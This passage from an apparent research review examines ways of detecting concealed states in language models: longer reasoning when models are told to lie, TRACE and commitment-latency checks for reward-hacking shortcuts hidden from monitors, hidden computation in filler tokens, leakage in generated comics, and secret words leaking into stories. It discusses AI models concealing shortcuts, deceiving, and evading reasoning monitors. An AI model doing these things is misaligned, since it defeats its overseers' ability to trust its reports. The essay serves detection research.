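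Each of three system prompts assigns the model a role. The truth-teller always says what is true, the liar always says what is false, and the bullshitter says things "without regard for" whether they are true or false. The liar was expected to reason the most, because it has to find the truth and then avoid it, and the bullshitter the least, because it doesn't need to find the truth.

The models mostly followed the first two prompts, as at least 99.9% of the truth-tellers' answers were correct and 96% to 98% of the liars' answers were wrong. After leaving out the exceptions, Morales and colleagues found that truthful answers used 10.3% fewer reasoning tokens than lies in Gemma, 50.9% fewer in GPT-OSS and 68.0% fewer in Qwen. The table shows the length of reasoning in each untruthful role divided by its length in the truthful one. The lengths are geometric means, which reduce the influence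 of a few very long answers, and those for Gemma cover only answers with some reasoning.

| Model | Liar ÷ truth-teller | Indifferent ÷ truth-teller | Correct answers in the indifferent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 1.11 | 1.10 | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.04 | 2.07 | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 3.13 | 4.05 | 41.2% |

The prediction about liars was right, but the one about the indifferent role was wrong for all three models. Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many tokens in the indifferent role as in the liar role, and Qwen used 29% more. This makes it doubtful that the extra reasoning comes from suppressing the truth.

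GPT-OSS's results give the clearest reason for doubt. In the indifferent role, it chose the correct answer 76% of the time, so it usually wasn't avoiding the truth, yet its reasoning was twice as long as the truth-teller's. If its correct answers had taken no more reasoning than the truth-teller's, its wrong answers would have needed about 21 times as much to produce the observed average. It is far more likely that the role made the correct answers longer too.

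The reasoning texts suggest several causes of the extra length. GPT-OSS sometimes identified the correct option, ruled it out because of the model's role, and then had to choose among the other three. This fits the original theory, although some of the extra length comes from the format, since a truth-teller has one suitable option and a liar has three. Part of Qwen's reasoning was about what the role required ("If I am a bullshitter, do I answer correctly?") and whether the prompt was testing its safety training. Morales and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with the indifferent role, which required the model to disregard the truth and think carefully at the same time.

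These are selected examples, and nobody has counted how often each kind of reasoning occurred. The experiment also lacks a control in which the model plays an honest but awkward role, like the sea captain suggested earlier. Without that control, the results show only that these models reason for longer under unusual instructions about truth, and we can't tell whether lying adds to the length.

The size of the effect also depended on the question. In Gemma, lying lengthened the reasoning by 22.7% on questions about applying a rule, but by only 1.6% on factual questions, which was not significant. In GPT-OSS, lies took 1.9 to 2.3 times as many tokens as truths across five topics. The ratio was largest for the non-moral questions, so immoral subject matter doesn't seem to explain the extra reasoning.

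A little evidence comes from models that nobody told to lie. Morales and colleagues cite an analysis by Taylor and Bergen (2026), which found that four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, produced longer reasoning when they misrepresented their own actions. That analysis was done after the fact, so it needs a planned repeat. An older hackathon report found that GPT-3.5 wrote fewer tokens when deceiving, but GPT-3.5 doesn't reason before it answers, so the report measured the length of its answers.

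### From a group difference to a single answer

Gemma sometimes skipped reasoning altogether, which makes it possible to work out how well one simple rule would do. It produced no reasoning in 28.4% of its truth-teller answers and 5.8% of its liar answers. Suppose a tester treats any reasoning as a sign of lying. The rule catches the 94.2% of lies that came with reasoning, but clears only the 28.4% of truthful answers that came without it:

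balanced accuracy = (0.942 + 0.284)/2 = 0.61

The false positive rate is 71.6%, so the rule labels most honest answers as lies. For the same data, Morales and colleagues report an odds ratio of 22.6, meaning that on a given question the odds of Gemma reasoning at all were 22.6 times as high when it played the liar. These figures are consistent because the odds ratio measures how strongly the role affects Gemma on a particular question, while balanced accuracy measures how well the rule separates lies from honest answers.

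The other effect sizes could mislead in the same way. Measured by partial η², the role explains 42% of the variation in reasoning length for Gemma, 90% for GPT-OSS and 97% for Qwen. This measure leaves out the differences between easy and hard questions, and averaging over repeats removes much of the chance variation, but both remain for someone who has only a single answer.

The percentages in the earlier results don't give an accuracy either, because they don't show how much individual answers vary. Lies from GPT-OSS had about twice as many reasoning tokens as truths, a difference of 0.71 in natural logarithms. With an invented standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithms in both groups, *d* would be 1.42 and the AUROC 0.84. With one of 1.0, also invented, *d* would be 0.71 and the AUROC 0.69. For Gemma's much smaller difference, the same two assumptions would give AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.53.

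Reasoning length would probably vary widely across a mixture of questions. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the complexity of the problem. A lie about a simple fact could use twice as many tokens as the honest answer and still use far fewer than an honest answer to a hard question. Token counts are therefore most useful to someone who can ask the same model the same question under a condition known to produce honesty. Morales and colleagues did not test how well token counts identify individual lies, with or without such a comparison.

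### TRACE and hidden shortcuts

A model can also hide that it did *less* work than its reasoning suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to get a high reward by using a flaw in the scoring or a clue left in the task, a known problem called reward hacking. If its written reasoning looks like an ordinary solution and leaves out the shortcut, the shortcut is a concealed state.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, deliberately trained models to do this. In one mathematics setting, they disguised the correct answer as a problem ID and put it before the question. In another, the scoring program accepted any negative number as correct. For programming tasks, they either included a solution in the prompt or gave full marks to any program containing the word "else".

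One of their examples asks how many ways there are to arrange seven books under certain restrictions. The model wrote a sensible-looking derivation that ended with 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. That product is 96, but 48 was the answer in the problem ID. A careful reader could notice the arithmetic error, but the model never mentions the ID in its reasoning.

Their method, TRACE, measures how soon the model can get the reward:

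1. Let the model write its full reasoning and answer.
2. Cut the reasoning at successive points, such as after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
3. At each point, add markers that end the reasoning and force an immediate answer. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut.
4. Score these answers with the same reward the model had in training, including any flaw, and take the average.
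5. Plot the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

A large area means that the model could get the reward early, before most of its reasoning. Suppose an honest answer has an average reward of 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.23. A model that uses a planted answer might get 0.6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.95. (These rewards are invented, and the area is not an AUROC, since it describes a single answer.)

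The cut-off is the average area for the same model before reinforcement learning. TRACE therefore needs no labelled examples of cheating, but it assumes the original model was not already using the shortcut. If it was, the cut-off will be too high and TRACE will miss some cases.

Wang and colleagues checked the method by changing the loophole. For example, if a model's answer fails when the problem ID contains a wrong number, the model was relying on the ID. They compared TRACE with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of cheating answers caught with the share of accusations that are right. With a small Qwen2.5 model trained on planted answers, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, against about 0.7 for the monitor. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. The monitors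 were also Qwen2.5 models, from 2024, so a current one might do better.

During training, reasoning length changed in similar ways in the models that learned to cheat and the models that didn't, so it did not help tell them apart. The TRACE score rose sharply only in the models that learned to cheat. A model can find its answer immediately and still write a derivation of normal length.

TRACE works poorly on tasks where a model can guess. With four options, a random forced answer gets the reward a quarter of the time before any reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions relied less on their written reasoning, so the method would be a poor fit for the 210 questions in the lying experiment. A model that habitually keeps writing after it has found the answer will also get a high score without cheating. In one programming setting, their smallest model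 learned to skip the reasoning, so there was none for TRACE to cut short.

### Self-commitment latency

TRACE needs a way of scoring answers, which testers often lack outside training. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, replaced the reward with the model's own final answer. They cut the reasoning every 30 tokens, forced five answers at each cut, and calculated

c(t) = share of forced answers at cut t that match the final answer

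Self-commitment latency is the share of the reasoning the model has written when c(t) first reaches 0.8, meaning four matches out of five. The experiment used 50 school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and a small Qwen2.5 model. The model solved each problem twice, once normally and once with the correct answer added to the prompt as a hint.

The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Using early commitment to detect the hint gave an AUROC of 0.878, and the model committed later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs. Mistakes don't explain the result, because the AUROC rose to 0.931 among the 40 problems that the model answered correctly both times. However, the method missed most of the cases in which the model answered incorrectly despite having the hint. There were only four such cases, with a median latency of 1.0.

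Shen and colleagues originally expected honest reasoning to sometimes move away from the final answer before returning to it. A measure of this backtracking did no better than chance (AUROC 0.52), and they reported it along with the measures that worked. Because latency was not the first cue they tried, the latency result needs to be repeated on new problems and other models.

Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt whenever they forced an early answer, which is a more serious weakness. A model given the hint "the answer is 42" can reply "42" immediately, whether or not it used the hint in its full solution. The high AUROC therefore mainly shows that the method can detect an available answer. Shen and colleagues accept this limit and describe early commitment as a reason for closer inspection, not proof of cheating.

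TRACE has stronger evidence on this point. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the same prompts, with the loophole included, to models that had learned to exploit it and models that hadn't. TRACE still separated the two groups' answers, so it was detecting more than the presence of the loophole.

Both methods also require a lot of computation and extensive access to the model. With 300 tokens of reasoning, a cut every 30 tokens and five answers at each cut, the tester must generate about 50 extra answers to check one. The tester also needs the reasoning text, though nobody has to interpret it, and must be able to make the model continue from a shortened version. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning, and its models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that supply the beginning of the answer. For such models, only the developer can use these methods in this form.

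A model instructed to lie writes more reasoning than one telling the truth, while a model using a hidden shortcut needs unusually little of its reasoning to reach its answer. These findings don't contradict each other, because writing more reasoning is different from needing more of it. But a tester has to choose beforehand whether to treat unusually long or unusually short reasoning as suspicious, because flagging both adds their false positives together. If each cut-off flags 5% of honest answers, together they flag 10%.

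### Reasoning that the tokens don't show

Measuring effort by token count assumes that more tokens mean more reasoning. Experiments with filler tokens show how this assumption can fail. A filler is a meaningless sequence, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, but the model performs a round of calculation at each token and may use these rounds to work on the problem.

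In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had models solve systems of equations without written reasoning. Adding filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Experiments on commercial models in 2023 had found no such benefit, so this seems to be an ability of more recent models.

Brauer and colleagues also found traces of the calculation inside the models. For one type of question, the models had to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. The researchers translated the activations at each filler token into the words or numbers they most resembled. The first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

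To check that the model was using this information, they copied the stored activations at the filler tokens from one question into another. On a simpler task, with 100 dots, this made the model give the other question's answer 13% of the time, and more often only made that answer more likely. The visible text was always the same row of dots, so neither its content nor its length could have revealed the difference.

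Filler text can also help a model with a hidden task. Baherwani and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply four-digit numbers, with a system prompt telling it to reply "N/A" whenever the answer was odd. Without filler, the model followed this rule on 33.5% of the problems with odd answers. When it counted from 1 to 100 before answering, the rate rose to 44.5%, with no loss of accuracy on the ordinary multiplications. Counting made no significant difference for two more complicated rules.

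The benefit varies widely. On plain multiplication, counting raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5 from 71.8% to 81.8% but did not help GLM-5, an open-weight model. Some of the gain may also come from something other than hidden work on the question. In one test on a Qwen model, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from receiving information from the earlier text, and some types of filler still improved accuracy. The extra tokens may have changed how the model processed the prompt. In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the filler, so the results show what models can do, but not whether they conceal reasoning this way in ordinary use.

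A model can also do substantial work without reasoning tokens. Kimi K2.5 solved 92% of the four-digit multiplications with neither reasoning nor filler. If a model can do that work while producing the answer, it may need no extra tokens for a short false denial such as "I have no information about your gender", so a normal token count is weak evidence of honesty.

Training can change the length of a model's reasoning without changing the work behind its answer. Baherwani and colleagues trained a Qwen model on pairs of questions, rewarding it for answering the second one correctly and for keeping the reasoning about that question to a small share of the total. The model learned to pad its reasoning about the first question, and deleting the padding did not make its second answer less accurate. Developers also have a reason to train on reasoning length, because every token costs money. A length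 cut-off that works for one version of a model may therefore fail for the next.

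## Reading generated images

A picture could show what a model is hiding, while a count of reasoning tokens can at most suggest that it is hiding something. In spring 2025, people shared comics that ChatGPT had drawn about its own life. Many showed chains and dread, although ChatGPT's written answers were mostly cheerful, and some readers wondered whether the comics revealed something the text left out. Whether they could depends first on which part of the system drew them.

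### One model or two

Suppose the bakery model passes written descriptions to a separate image generator, and someone asks the model to draw the user's trip. The model writes "a person buying bread in a French bakery", and the generator draws a woman. The generator receives only this description, not the conversation, so it would have drawn a woman just as often for a male user. If the description had specified a woman, a tester could have found that out by reading the description.

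In general, a picture made this way can't carry more information about a concealed state than the description does. If S is the concealed state, D the description and V the picture, then

I(S; V) ≤ I(S; D)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The generator can lose information about S but cannot add any, as long as it receives only the description. It can add its own mistakes, however. The newsletter Interconnects gives the example of systems that drew elephants when users had asked for none, and explains that the gap between the rewritten prompt and the generator made such faults harder to trace.

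Other models generate images themselves. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded in GPT-4o's architecture, and OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) adds that it draws on the model's knowledge and the chat so far. Information the model never puts into words could therefore influence the picture, such as whether the customer in the bakery is a woman. Only images from this kind of system could provide evidence about the model separate from its text.

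Outsiders can't easily tell how a commercial system works. According to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*, OpenAI calls its method autoregressive, meaning the model produces an image piece by piece, as it does text. Interconnects reports a guess that a diffusion model, which refines a rough image in steps, then finishes the picture. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) looked for evidence in the images by training a classifier to tell the two methods apart. If a diffusion stage starts from the language model's own rough image, it would not limit the picture to what a description contains.

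This uncertainty also affects research on unified multimodal models, which both interpret and generate images. *UReason* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) leaves out closed systems because it was unclear whether each was a single model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Zekas et al., 2026) lists OpenAI's system as two models, GPT-5 and gpt-image-1.5, and gives no score for the consistency between them. Testers who need to be sure that a single model does both tasks can use one whose weights and architecture are public.

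### Sad comics and calm text

Soon after GPT-4o's new image feature appeared, Tan and eggsyntax (*Show, not tell*, April 2025) compared the model's written answers with its images on topics such as shutdown and changes to its goals. They also tried to reproduce viral examples, and some attempts failed. This isn't surprising, because people share the most striking images. If one request in 100 produced a frightening comic and 10,000 people tried it, about 100 of them would have one to share.

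The results on shutdown are better evidence because they include a count for each format. GPT-4o expressed sadness in 2 of 12 texts and 11 of 12 comics. If format made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0006 (two-sided Fisher test). The rates are less certain, with 95% intervals of about 5% to 45% for text and 65% to 99% for comics.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for this model and topic. But the comparison includes no answers known to be honest or known to conceal something, so it can't yield an AUROC. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o had an attitude to shutdown that it could hide. Either the comics or the text might be closer to whatever drives its behaviour, or neither might be.

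### Explanations that need no hidden attitude

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to write calmly about itself but given its images less of this training. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Modal Aphasia* that safety training in text can fail to carry over to images. They taught Janus-Pro, an open-weight model, to draw feet when given the phrase "secondary balance units", then trained it in text to refuse requests for pictures of feet. It refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words, but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase.

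OpenAI may not have left the same gap in GPT-4o. In its announcement, OpenAI credits "aggressive post-training" with making the images useful and consistent, but doesn't discuss how the model portrays itself. Even if the images did receive less training, they would not necessarily be more truthful. With less correction, a model may rely more on patterns in its original training data, which probably includes many stories about machines that fear being switched off.

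Mills, in *AI Self Portraits Aren't Accurate*, explains the comics as role-play. ChatGPT predicts what a character called ChatGPT would say, and its system prompt gives that character restrictive rules. In a story, a comic by such a character would probably be ominous, so the model draws an ominous one. Mills found that the comics changed suddenly when the request included another idea, such as how cool it is not to feel pain. This is evidence against a fixed attitude behind the drawings, though a cheerful suggestion can also change what a person draws.

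Some of the comics also show experiences that ChatGPT could not have had, because at the time each conversation began without any memory of the others. In one, ChatGPT is tired of yet another jailbreak attempt (a trick to get around its rules), and in another it complains of constant input.

The conventions of comics may matter too. A comic usually needs a conflict and an ending, and a speech bubble leaves little room for qualifications. In a comment on *Show, not tell*, Biddulph tested whether the format could explain the difference. Text written as a short handwritten note became defiant, and long text inside an image became bland.

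If images gave access to a more candid model, long text in an image should have been candid too. The explanation that images receive lighter training has the same problem, because it doesn't explain why an image's tone would depend on the length of its text. Biddulph's test was informal, and defiance and sadness are different measures. Still, the test varied the format separately from the channel, which a comparison of ordinary text with comics cannot do.

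### Whether cheerful text proves more

Mills also argues that the comics are inaccurate. If language models have emotions at all, Mills reasons, the emotions would consist of active features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to concepts such as sadness. A generally miserable model would then have active sadness features even while proofreading an email. But Mills thinks the features behind the bleak comics are almost certainly inactive in ordinary conversations, because features exist to predict certain kinds of responses and ChatGPT answers most questions cheerfully.

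One reader replied that cheerful behaviour would be a terrible measure of happiness in people, especially at work, where they may have to appear happy. ChatGPT's instructions give it a similar role. The reader wanted someone to measure the features directly.

This is a good objection, because Mills's inference assumes that the text reflects the model's internal state, which is the point in dispute. Gekhman and colleagues' results also cast doubt on this assumption by showing that a model's internal states can contain information its words don't.

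Another reader cited an Anthropic analysis in which the most active feature when someone asked Claude about itself was one associated with an insincere "I'm fine". Mills replied that this question was again about the model itself, and knew of no evidence that models ruminate when asked about the weather. Mills also pointed out that a feature for pretending to be fine would be hard to identify if it were active almost all the time, because researchers identify a feature by looking for what the occasions when it is active have in common.

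Mills conceded that none of this proves AI systems aren't sad, and claimed only that the comics are not persuasive evidence that they are. A simple calculation supports this claim. Suppose role-play alone makes 90% of such comics sad (an invented figure). Even if a model with a hidden dread of shutdown always drew sad comics, it would be only about 1.11 times (1/0.9) as likely to draw one as a model without that dread.

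Psychologists have faced a similar problem with projective drawing tests, in which an examiner interprets the details of a person's drawing of, say, a human figure. In *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques*, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb (2000) reviewed the main projective methods and found support for a small number of scores from inkblot and storytelling tests, and even less evidence that figure drawings are valid. Examiners can also see patterns that aren't there. In a 1967 experiment by Chapman and Chapman, students looked at drawings paired with symptoms that had no relation to them, but still reported the links that many clinicians believed in, such as unusual eyes in drawings by suspicious people. Someone who expects to find a trapped AI could misread its comics in the same way.

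### When pictures and text disagree without concealment

A model's pictures often contradict its words even when the model has no reason to hide anything. A tester who looked for any such contradiction, instead of relying on self-portraits, would therefore have only weak evidence of concealment.

In *UReason*, Yang and colleagues gave eight open models tasks in which they had to work out what to draw, such as the number of objects left after a story had added and removed some. The models reasoned in text, wrote a final description of the picture, and then drew it. One model, Bagel, reasoned correctly in 93.4% of cases, but only 17.8% of its pictures met the requirements, so in at least 75% of the tasks its reasoning was right and its picture was wrong. A tester who took these contradictions as signs that the model was hiding something would have been wrong in a large number of cases.

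When Yang and colleagues kept only Bagel's final description and removed the original request and the earlier reasoning, 62.6% of the pictures were correct. Accuracy was lower with the earlier text included. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, since repeating the description eight times reduced accuracy by only 6 percentage points. Yang and colleagues suspect that the earlier text interferes with the drawing. This gives some support to the idea of leakage, because text that the final description leaves out can affect the picture, though here the effect was mostly to make the picture wrong.

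In trained concealment, the hidden fact is in the model's weights and not in the conversation. Several experiments have tested whether facts learned in one form can be used in another:

| Experiment and model | How the model learned the facts | Correct in text | Correct in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, BLIP3o | Edits made through text | 76% | 19% |
| *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Bagel | Text about invented characters | not given | 6% |
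| Li and colleagues, SenseNova-U1 | Images showing numbers | 0% | 88% |
| Aerni and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 | General training | 55% | 94% |

In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of the text component in three models to change facts, for example making a model state that apples are blue. They then asked for pictures without mentioning the changed fact. The figures in the table come from the combination of model and editing method that did best on images. The text score is generous because only the first token of the answer had to be right. Asking the edited model to reason about the fact in text before drawing improved the pictures in all nine combinations, but never raised accuracy above 28.3%.

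*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) used invented characters such as Kaelorix, whose favourite fruit is strawberries. Four models learned these profiles from text and then had to draw, for instance, "Kaelorix's favorite fruit". Without reasoning first, they produced a correct picture in 4% to 16% of cases. Reasoning in text first raised the score of one model, Bagel, from 6% to 44%.

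Both results give testers less reason to expect a concealed fact to appear in a picture. A fact the model learned through text appears in the picture much more reliably if the model writes it down first, and a model that is hiding the fact may never write it down. If it does write the fact in its reasoning, as the bakery model did, a tester who can read the reasoning doesn't need the picture.

Facts learned from images can be equally hard for a model to state in text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained three models on pictures of invented things, such as a player's jersey with the number 10. The captions never gave the number. SenseNova-U1 learned to draw the right number in 88% of cases but never gave it correctly in text. Li and colleagues then trained the models to answer written questions about half of the items.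 All three still failed on every number in the other half.

Aerni and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 drew well-known film posters much more accurately than it described them. Its pictures of nine posters were near-perfect copies that failed only about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, while its written descriptions failed 45%. For the second Harry Potter film, it wrote that Harry was holding a wand, although the poster shows a sword. A tester who saw the correct object in the picture and the wrong one in the text might suspect that the model was hiding what it knew. Aerni and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that websites are more likely to follow a film's title with its poster than with a description of it.

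Agreement between text and pictures isn't a sign of honesty either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Zekas and colleagues scored how well models drew each fact in a scene and how well they answered a question about it. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement for a fact is

1 − |drawing score − answer score|

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 0.706. MMaDA, an open model, came third with 0.630, but largely because it got the same facts wrong in both tasks. When the researchers also took accuracy into account, its score fell to 0.144. The format of a question matters even when models don't have to draw. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 models gave inconsistent answers to the same questions presented as text and as images.

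### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether pictures reveal a fact that a model has learned to deny in text. The experiments above supply most of what such a study would need:

1. **Train models with opposite secrets.** The tester starts with an open-weight model that generates images itself. Several copies learn through text that the user is a woman, and several others that the user is a man. All learn to use the fact in other tasks, such as French translation, and to deny knowing it when someone asks. Using several copies of each kind makes it less likely that an accident of training will look like leakage.

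2. **Include models that admit the fact.** These show how often the fact reaches a picture when nothing is hidden. If their pictures don't show it either, a negative result for the concealing models says nothing about concealment.

3. **Use neutral requests.** The tester could ask for a picture of the user buying bread, without mentioning gender, and should include many different scenes.

4. **Match the formats.** Each model should produce a comic and a written comic script, a short note as text and as an image, and a long letter in both forms. The tester should also send the written scripts to a separate image generator. If its pictures reveal the secret just as well, the model's own pictures add nothing to its words.

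5. **Keep the raters blind.** Raters see one output at a time and guess the user's gender, without knowing which model produced it. To compare the wording of notes and letters, they should read typed transcripts, so that they can't tell which ones came from images.

The effect may well be small. Suppose the hidden fact determines the person's gender in 16% of the pictures. This is the highest rate that *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* reports for any model that didn't reason first. If half of the remaining pictures show a woman, models with the "woman" secret will draw a woman 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58% of the time, and models with the "man" secret will do so 42% of the time. Guessing the secret from one picture would then give a balanced accuracy of only 0.58.

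The tester would need about 150 independent pictures for each secret to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Comparing one secret with models that have no secret and draw a woman half the time would take about 600 pictures in each group, so comparing opposite secrets is much more efficient. The tester would need more pictures if those from the same scene or the same copy resemble one another.

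The same design could test the explanations for the shutdown comics. Researchers would train some copies to avoid shutdown in simulated tasks and others to accept it, while training all of them to give the same calm answer in text. If the shutdown-avoiding copies drew sadder comics, the pictures would reveal something about the hidden attitude. If both groups drew equally sad comics, role-play and the conventions of the format would be better explanations. Raters should score how sad each comic is, because a yes/no count could hardly show a difference if nearly all the comics are sad, as 11 of GPT-4o's 12 were.

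## Reading theme, style and formatting

Like pictures, stories leave a model many choices, and an unrelated idea in the prompt can influence those choices. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this effect semantic leakage. For example, if a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, the model may make him a school bus driver. The effect appeared in every model tested and was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Holtzman and West tested whether a model can keep an idea out of its writing when told to.

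### Guessing a secret word

Holtzman and West used 15 secret words: five objects such as "umbrella", five abstract ideas such as "entropy", and five words they considered neutral, such as "invoice". Under the main instruction, the writer had to keep its word completely hidden and not hint at it in its story, which was five to eight paragraphs long. By default, the guesser that tried to match stories to words was the same model as the writer.

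The discrimination task compares two stories with different secret words, and the detection task compares a story that has a secret word with one that doesn't. The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the guesser the word in the detection task too, so neither task tests whether a reader could notice that a story is hiding something unknown.

DeepSeek's model chose the first story 76% of the time when it saw each pair in only one order, so showing every pair in both orders mattered. For comparison, some writers received the word without being told to hide it, and others received no word.

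The table shows how often guessers chose the right story in the discrimination task. The last column shows how often they named the exact word within 20 guesses, without being given it, when the writer had the main instruction.

| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations | Same, guesser told to look for avoidance | Exact word named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 38.8% | 8 of 30 |
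| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 59.5% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 48.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 34.3% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 69.8% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | – | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 1 of 30 |

With the main instruction, guessers could read five of the seven models, with accuracies from 64% to 79%. Detection accuracy was similar for the same five, from 60% to 80%. No story contained the secret word, so the guessers had to rely on theme. When the secret word was "lighthouse", for example, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

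These percentages are less certain than they look. The significance tests treat each model's 420 trials as independent, but the trials appear to come from only 15 stories, each paired with the other 14. GPT-5.4's accuracy ranged from 0% for "bracket" to 100% for "entropy". If accuracy varies between words with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points (an invented figure that fits this range), the standard error is about 35/√15, or 9 points, instead of the 2.4 points expected from independent trials. A score of 78% would still be three standard errors above chance, but 41.9% would be less than one standard error below chance.

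Holtzman and West also repeated the experiment on five models with 15 random nouns and with 15 words each model picked itself. Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored between 60% and 78%, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% and 32.6%. All five models scored lower with the random nouns than with the original words. GPT-5.4's reversal is probably real, because it scored below chance with all three sets of words. The evidence for Gemini's small reversal is much weaker.

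The clues are in the text and don't depend on a model recognising its own habits. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secret words 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did. Naming a word without a list of candidates was much harder. Guessers managed it in 45 of 210 attempts, and they were told when a guess was wrong, which only someone who knew the secret could do.

### A word in the prompt is not a belief

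The word leaked even when writers received it without being told to hide it, and guessers were right 97% to 100% of the time for four models. Telling those models not to reveal the word made guessers less accurate, while accuracy for Opus was 78% either way. The theme is therefore a clue to what is in the prompt, whether or not the model is concealing it.

This makes false alarms likely in ordinary use, because a conversation contains many words that nobody is hiding. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine models with prompts that linked a concept to one person and then continued with a sentence about someone else. The concept still influenced the continuation in all nine models, and four showed more leakage than when both parts were about the same person. A violin in a story could come from a secret instruction, a concert the user mentioned earlier, or chance.

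A single secret word also differs from most things a tester would want to find. It is in the prompt throughout the writing, so the model can draw on it at every token, whereas a goal or belief trained into the model's weights might not influence an unrelated story. Holtzman and West acknowledge that real confidential information is more complicated than one word and that they did not formally test human readers.

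### Why stories leak and short jokes don't

Leakage depended heavily on what the model had to write. For jokes of about 12 words, accuracy was between 46% and 55% for the five models that did every task. For jokes with a long set-up, about as long as the stories, accuracy was 72% for Sonnet and 70% for DeepSeek, but only 57% for Llama. For five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice, it was 71% for Llama and between 45% and 53% for the others.

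Holtzman and West attribute this to the number of open choices. Suppose a secret multiplies the odds of a related option by 1.5. If the model was equally likely to set a scene in an office or an orchestra, the secret "violin" raises the orchestra's probability from 50% to 60%. If the office already had a probability of 99%, the same influence raises the orchestra's probability only from 1% to about 1.5%, and the output almost never changes.

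Short jokes are like the second case. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets and one about a library for the other four. It also told the library joke every time it had no secret. A reader can't learn the secret from output that stays the same whatever the secret is.

In a story, small influences add up. Suppose a story with a secret takes the related option 60% of the time and a story without it does so 50% of the time. A guesser that can see one such choice in each story will pick the right story 55% of the time. With 20 independent choices, it will be right about 74% of the time, which is close to the scores of the more readable models. (These numbers are invented, and choices in a real story are not independent.)

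Length alone isn't enough, since the essays were nearly as long as the stories. Holtzman and West attribute the difference to the essay's rigid structure, but the models could still choose the topic. With the secret "violin", Llama wrote about the power of live music. Perhaps the other models reused a few topics, as Opus did with its jokes. A tester could check this by counting how often each topic appears across secrets.

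Guessers identified the secrets of larger models more often. They did no better than chance with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters but scored 84% with one of 70 billion. With Google's Gemma 3, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West cite *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) for a similar trend, and suggest that larger models attend better to the prompt and write more varied text. By default, each model also judged its own stories. If that was the case here, the small models may have been poor guessers. The three Llama models also came from different releases, so they differed in more than size.

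Other ideas in the prompt can weaken the signal from the secret. In one condition, the writer was instructed to avoid thinking about the secret by focusing on a decoy word, and to mention neither. For Llama, accuracy fell to 51% on the real secret and was 71% on the decoy. The decoy also redirected part of the signal for every other model except Sonnet.

In 75 attempts to name a word from these stories, guessers found the secret 12 times, the decoy 9 times and never both. Holtzman and West conclude that the model writes towards one idea or the other. But if the two outcomes were independent, they would coincide only 1.4 times on average, and in about one in five sets of 75 attempts they would not coincide at all, so chance could explain why they never did. The decoy results do suggest that a long conversation could hide a secret among many other influences, which Holtzman and West also consider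 possible.

### When hiding reverses the cue

Under a stronger instruction, the writer had to avoid any theme, image or word that someone could associate with the secret. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at more than 90 miles an hour. Guessers looking for "patience" tended to choose the other story, so for every model except DeepSeek their accuracy fell well below chance.

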